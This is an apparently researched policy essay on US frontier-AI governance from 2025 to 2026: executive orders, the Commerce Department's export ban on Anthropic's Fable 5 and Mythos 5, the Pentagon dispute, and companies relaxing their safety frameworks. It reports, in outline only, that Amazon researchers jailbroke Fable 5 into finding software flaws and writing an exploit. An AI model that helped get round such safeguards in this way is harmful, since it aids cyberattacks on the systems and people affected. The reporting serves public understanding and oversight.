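| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Looser, if it succeeds |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump calls off an order on testing before release | None |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs a similar order with a shorter review | Tighter, but voluntary |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | Much tighter |
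| 26 June 2026 | Selected US bodies regain one of the models | Partly looser |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | Looser |
| August 2026 | White House completes a testing framework but keeps it private | Tighter, but voluntary |

### From revocation to voluntary testing

Joe Biden's 2023 AI order required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes. His administration also rescinded a Biden rule that placed export controls on model weights.

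The December 2025 order targeted the states by restricting federal funds, including broadband money, for those that don't comply with a proposed national framework, according to *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, and state legislators of both parties told Axios' *AI+ Government* that they would keep passing AI laws.

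The administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos model to Project Glasswing, a small group of companies and agencies. Members were to use the model's hacking skills to find and fix flaws in their own systems. By May the White House had drafted an order on testing such models before release and had invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump cancelled the ceremony, then signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

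Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

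The order's 30-day review period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, although accounts of the order often describe it as a delay before general release. A longer review would therefore also delay the people who are supposed to use the model for defence. If a developer finished a model on 1 March and the government used all its time, those partners could get it on 31 March under the signed order, compared with 30 May under the draft. But the shorter period also gave officials less time to find dangers.

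The order, by its own terms, does not authorize compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president would have needed statutory authority to impose licensing anyway. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that a voluntary scheme does almost nothing to protect people. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the scheme was voluntary only in name and that officials would use it to extend their control. His worry looked better founded ten days later.

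### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a prompt that got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently helped trigger what followed.

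At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. This tightening, aimed at foreign nationals, therefore cut off American users too.

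The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the prompt had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It said recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

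Anthropic's later tests support its account of what the jailbreak produced. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. But Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, so a flaw in its safeguards could expose far more than one in Haiku's. Officials therefore had some reason to worry about what a better version of the attack might do, even though the one they had seen did little.

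The government eased the ban in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. The public regained Fable 5 the next day. This restored the earlier access but not the same product, though Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls it a return to the earlier status quo. Anthropic had added a classifier that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its research.

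These additions fit a pattern described in *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on Washington's growing control over AI. He thinks officials typically begin with a drastic restriction, retreat under criticism, and keep part of what they imposed, and he expects this to recur. If he is right, each reversal would leave controls tighter, whereas critics of partial relaxation usually fear that loosening will spread. This episode left stricter safeguards and closer supervision than before, though one episode can't establish a pattern.

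### Harm and benefit after the lifting

Accounts of the lifting of the controls describe regained access but don't link any attack to it. Most were published within days, too early for much harm to have surfaced. To blame the lifting for a later attack, an investigator would also have to show that Fable 5 gave the attacker help that no other model could have. Anthropic's tests suggest that the Amazon jailbreak would not have provided such help. FAR.AI tried and failed to jailbreak Fable 5 into helping with serious attacks, which suggests that the model was well defended but doesn't show how much the new classifier contributed.

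Even if the 18 days of restrictions had a large effect on attacks, it would be hard to detect by comparing attacks during the ban with attacks before and after it. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the ban began, and rival models stayed available throughout. Attackers may also take weeks to use a flaw, and victims may take months to notice.

The benefits of lifting the ban are hard to measure. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, notes that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access days later. Lifting the ban allowed Anthropic to resume such arrangements. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that foreign defenders fixed as a result, or failed to fix while waiting.

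### The Pentagon dispute

The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months before the export ban. In Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI plan, says Anthropic signed a contract in June 2024 for the military to use Claude in classified work. The contract prohibited, among other things, mass domestic surveillance and weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. He says Trump's Defense Department expanded the contract in July 2025 with essentially the same limits.

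That autumn a new official, Emil Michael, judged the limits too burdensome and tried to renegotiate them. Ball believes Anthropic gave way on some points but not on surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon ended the contract. It could simply have found another supplier, but it also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies under foreign-state influence, such as Huawei. Anthropic was the first American company to receive it. Military contractors could no longer use Claude, though it was unclear at first whether the ban covered all their work or only their work for the Pentagon.

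When the export ban began, the designation was still in force and Anthropic was fighting it in court. On 5 June, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. Yet at the same time, according to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations.

By Ball's account, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits before Anthropic relaxed any of them. Relaxing some didn't satisfy the Pentagon, which still wanted the rest removed, but that doesn't show that concessions invite further demands. The privacy-erosion experiment that the dispute prompted can't settle whether they do, because it didn't test a change in a contract.

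### Why policy kept changing direction

One explanation is that deregulation had left the government without a settled procedure. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) shows how officials had to improvise. The Commerce Department probably relied on its power to tell a company by private letter, without public consultation, that it needs an export licence. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export law to control access to an AI model. Foreign customers' use of American software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export. Rozenshtein, who has since joined Anthropic's staff, nevertheless considered the legal theory plausible. A Harvard Law Review essay expresses more doubt about treating access to a model as an export.

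The letter gave no detailed reason for the ban, and there was no published test that Anthropic could pass to end it, so the company and the government had to bargain over both. The framework Trump had ordered on 2 June might have provided a procedure, but agencies had until 1 August to design it. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene company by company without clear rules.

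Deregulation is only partly to blame, though. Biden's order made companies report test results but gave no procedure for recalling a model. His export rule covered the weights, which stay on Anthropic's computers when customers use Fable 5, so it wouldn't have fitted this case well either. If Trump had kept both, officials would have had more information in June but probably no better way to act on it, because Congress had never passed the law they needed.

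A second explanation is that capabilities changed faster than policy. Lewis Brisbois attributes the June order to the emergence of new frontier models, and Leicht reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent got involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had vetted these partners. The change in capabilities explains why an administration hostile to regulation started to restrict models, but not why officials banned Fable 5 and then allowed it again, because the underlying model's abilities were the same on both dates.

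The third explanation for the ban is the government's feud with Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), from the defence-market research firm Forecast International, attributes the ban partly to "bad blood". But the warning came from Amazon, which had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. OpenAI, which had no such feud, also had to hold back a release, although it received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

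| Event | No settled procedure | New capabilities | Feud with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump shelves, then signs, the testing order | Explains little | Explains why officials wanted one | Explains little |
| Ban of 12 June | Explains the improvised method | Explains the alarm | May explain the choice of target |
| Ban lifted on 30 June | Explains the private bargaining | Explains little | Fits a truce |
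| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |

None of the three explains Trump's change of mind in May, which seems to have come from a struggle between advisers. Sacks and several technology executives opposed an order, while officials alarmed about security wanted one. Over the whole sequence, it seems most likely that new capabilities created the pressure to act and that, with no procedure in place, each decision depended on who had the president's attention. The feud probably made the action against Anthropic harsher, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial.

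So the sequence only partly fits the definition of a reversal, because the government tightened controls after loosening them but did not restore the ones it had removed. Biden's order had required companies to submit reports, whereas under the new system the government asks companies for the models themselves, and they can decline, at least officially.

### Company policies and what rivals do

With few federal requirements in force, many of the limits on frontier models came from companies' own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. For example, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. These policies are voluntary, so the companies can rewrite them.

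OpenAI did so in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk under the framework and added a clause allowing it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

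The last condition limits how such clauses could interact. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, two companies with this clause are both at 8, and each must stay at least one point above any rival it responds to. Neither can start a decline, because neither has a weaker rival to respond to. If a third company without the clause releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3, the other two could drop to 4. One careless release would then greatly weaken safeguards across the industry, though the condition about overall risk might still prevent this.

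Anthropic loosened its policy too. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards would be adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pushing ahead. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a duty to publish regular reports on risk.

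It is hard to establish whether one company's loosening led others to follow. In October 2024, before OpenAI adopted its clause, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on what other developers did. Three similar provisions in about six months could be imitation, but the companies faced the same competition and could have reached the same idea separately. Kaplan's explanation is better evidence that rivals influence companies' decisions, although he was describing the race in general rather than a response to a particular rule change.

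AI products provide some evidence against a general loosening of controls. Rival chatbots did not follow Grok in undressing people in photos, and OpenAI abandoned its plan for erotic chats. A company can also loosen its promises about future models while tightening controls on its current product. Anthropic weakened its written pledge in February, but in June it launched Fable 5 with the widest safety margin it had ever used, blocking many requests it knew were probably harmless. It had doubled the number of staff working on those safeguards in the month before the launch.

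The Pentagon dispute makes it harder to trust companies to hold out alone, because a customer that can switch suppliers has less reason to accept any one company's restrictions. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems at about the time the department turned against Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so this wasn't clearly a relaxation.

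### The case for lighter controls

People who favour loosening controls first cite innovation. Ball wants government to rely on markets, which reward useful products, and on courts, which make companies pay for the harm they cause. Legislators could then pass narrow laws for any remaining harms. He thinks that even clever people usually guess wrong about a new technology, and that laws written in advance make those guesses binding. He says the EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover many of the things American voters now worry about.

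This is a good argument against detailed rules for harms that nobody has seen, but it is weaker for harms too large for any court to compensate. The June ban also shows a practical problem with waiting, because officials who have no rules ready will still act when something frightens them, and may act more severely than a law would have allowed. Ball does not defend how the administration treated Anthropic, and his case for light regulation would be stronger if it included a narrow law on emergencies.

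The second argument is competition with China. Trump said he had dropped the May draft because he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models abroad. Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7 supports the narrower point that banning Fable 5 did not keep that ability from foreigners. But someone worried about China could want looser access to models and tighter control of chips. Schneider's podcast quotes the complaint that Canadians couldn't use American models while loopholes still let the chips that make such models reach China.

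The third argument, and probably the strongest in this case, is that defenders need good models. A hospital or a small bank can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and attackers may find the flaw with a model that its developer can't withdraw. Chatham House adds that excluding allied governments and their safety institutes leaves them less able to help in a shared crisis, such as a financial crash. But the argument supports giving defenders early access more than releasing a model to everybody at once, because a head start is useful only if attackers don't get it too.

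### The position in December 2026

In early August the largest developers agreed to the voluntary framework at a White House meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration would not publish it, so smaller companies couldn't learn which models it covered or who would count as a trusted partner. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 13 October. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the June order a licensing system in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the same of the August framework. The two think tanks are on opposite sides of American politics, which makes their agreement more persuasive. But outsiders haven't read the framework, so they can't tell how much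 choice it leaves companies.

Another order and an agreement with industry followed on 29 September. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance presented them as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump's statements have varied. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

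Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. Leicht supported the bill earlier in the year, partly because it gives outside evaluators a role and would keep expertise from gathering in the intelligence agencies.
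- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms their models cause.

Any of these could help test the first explanation for the volatility. The missing procedure was probably a large part of the problem if bans and exemptions became more predictable after a regulator published criteria, but not if presidents kept making exceptions for favoured or disfavoured companies. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Until then, officials could still send a company the kind of letter that Anthropic received in June.
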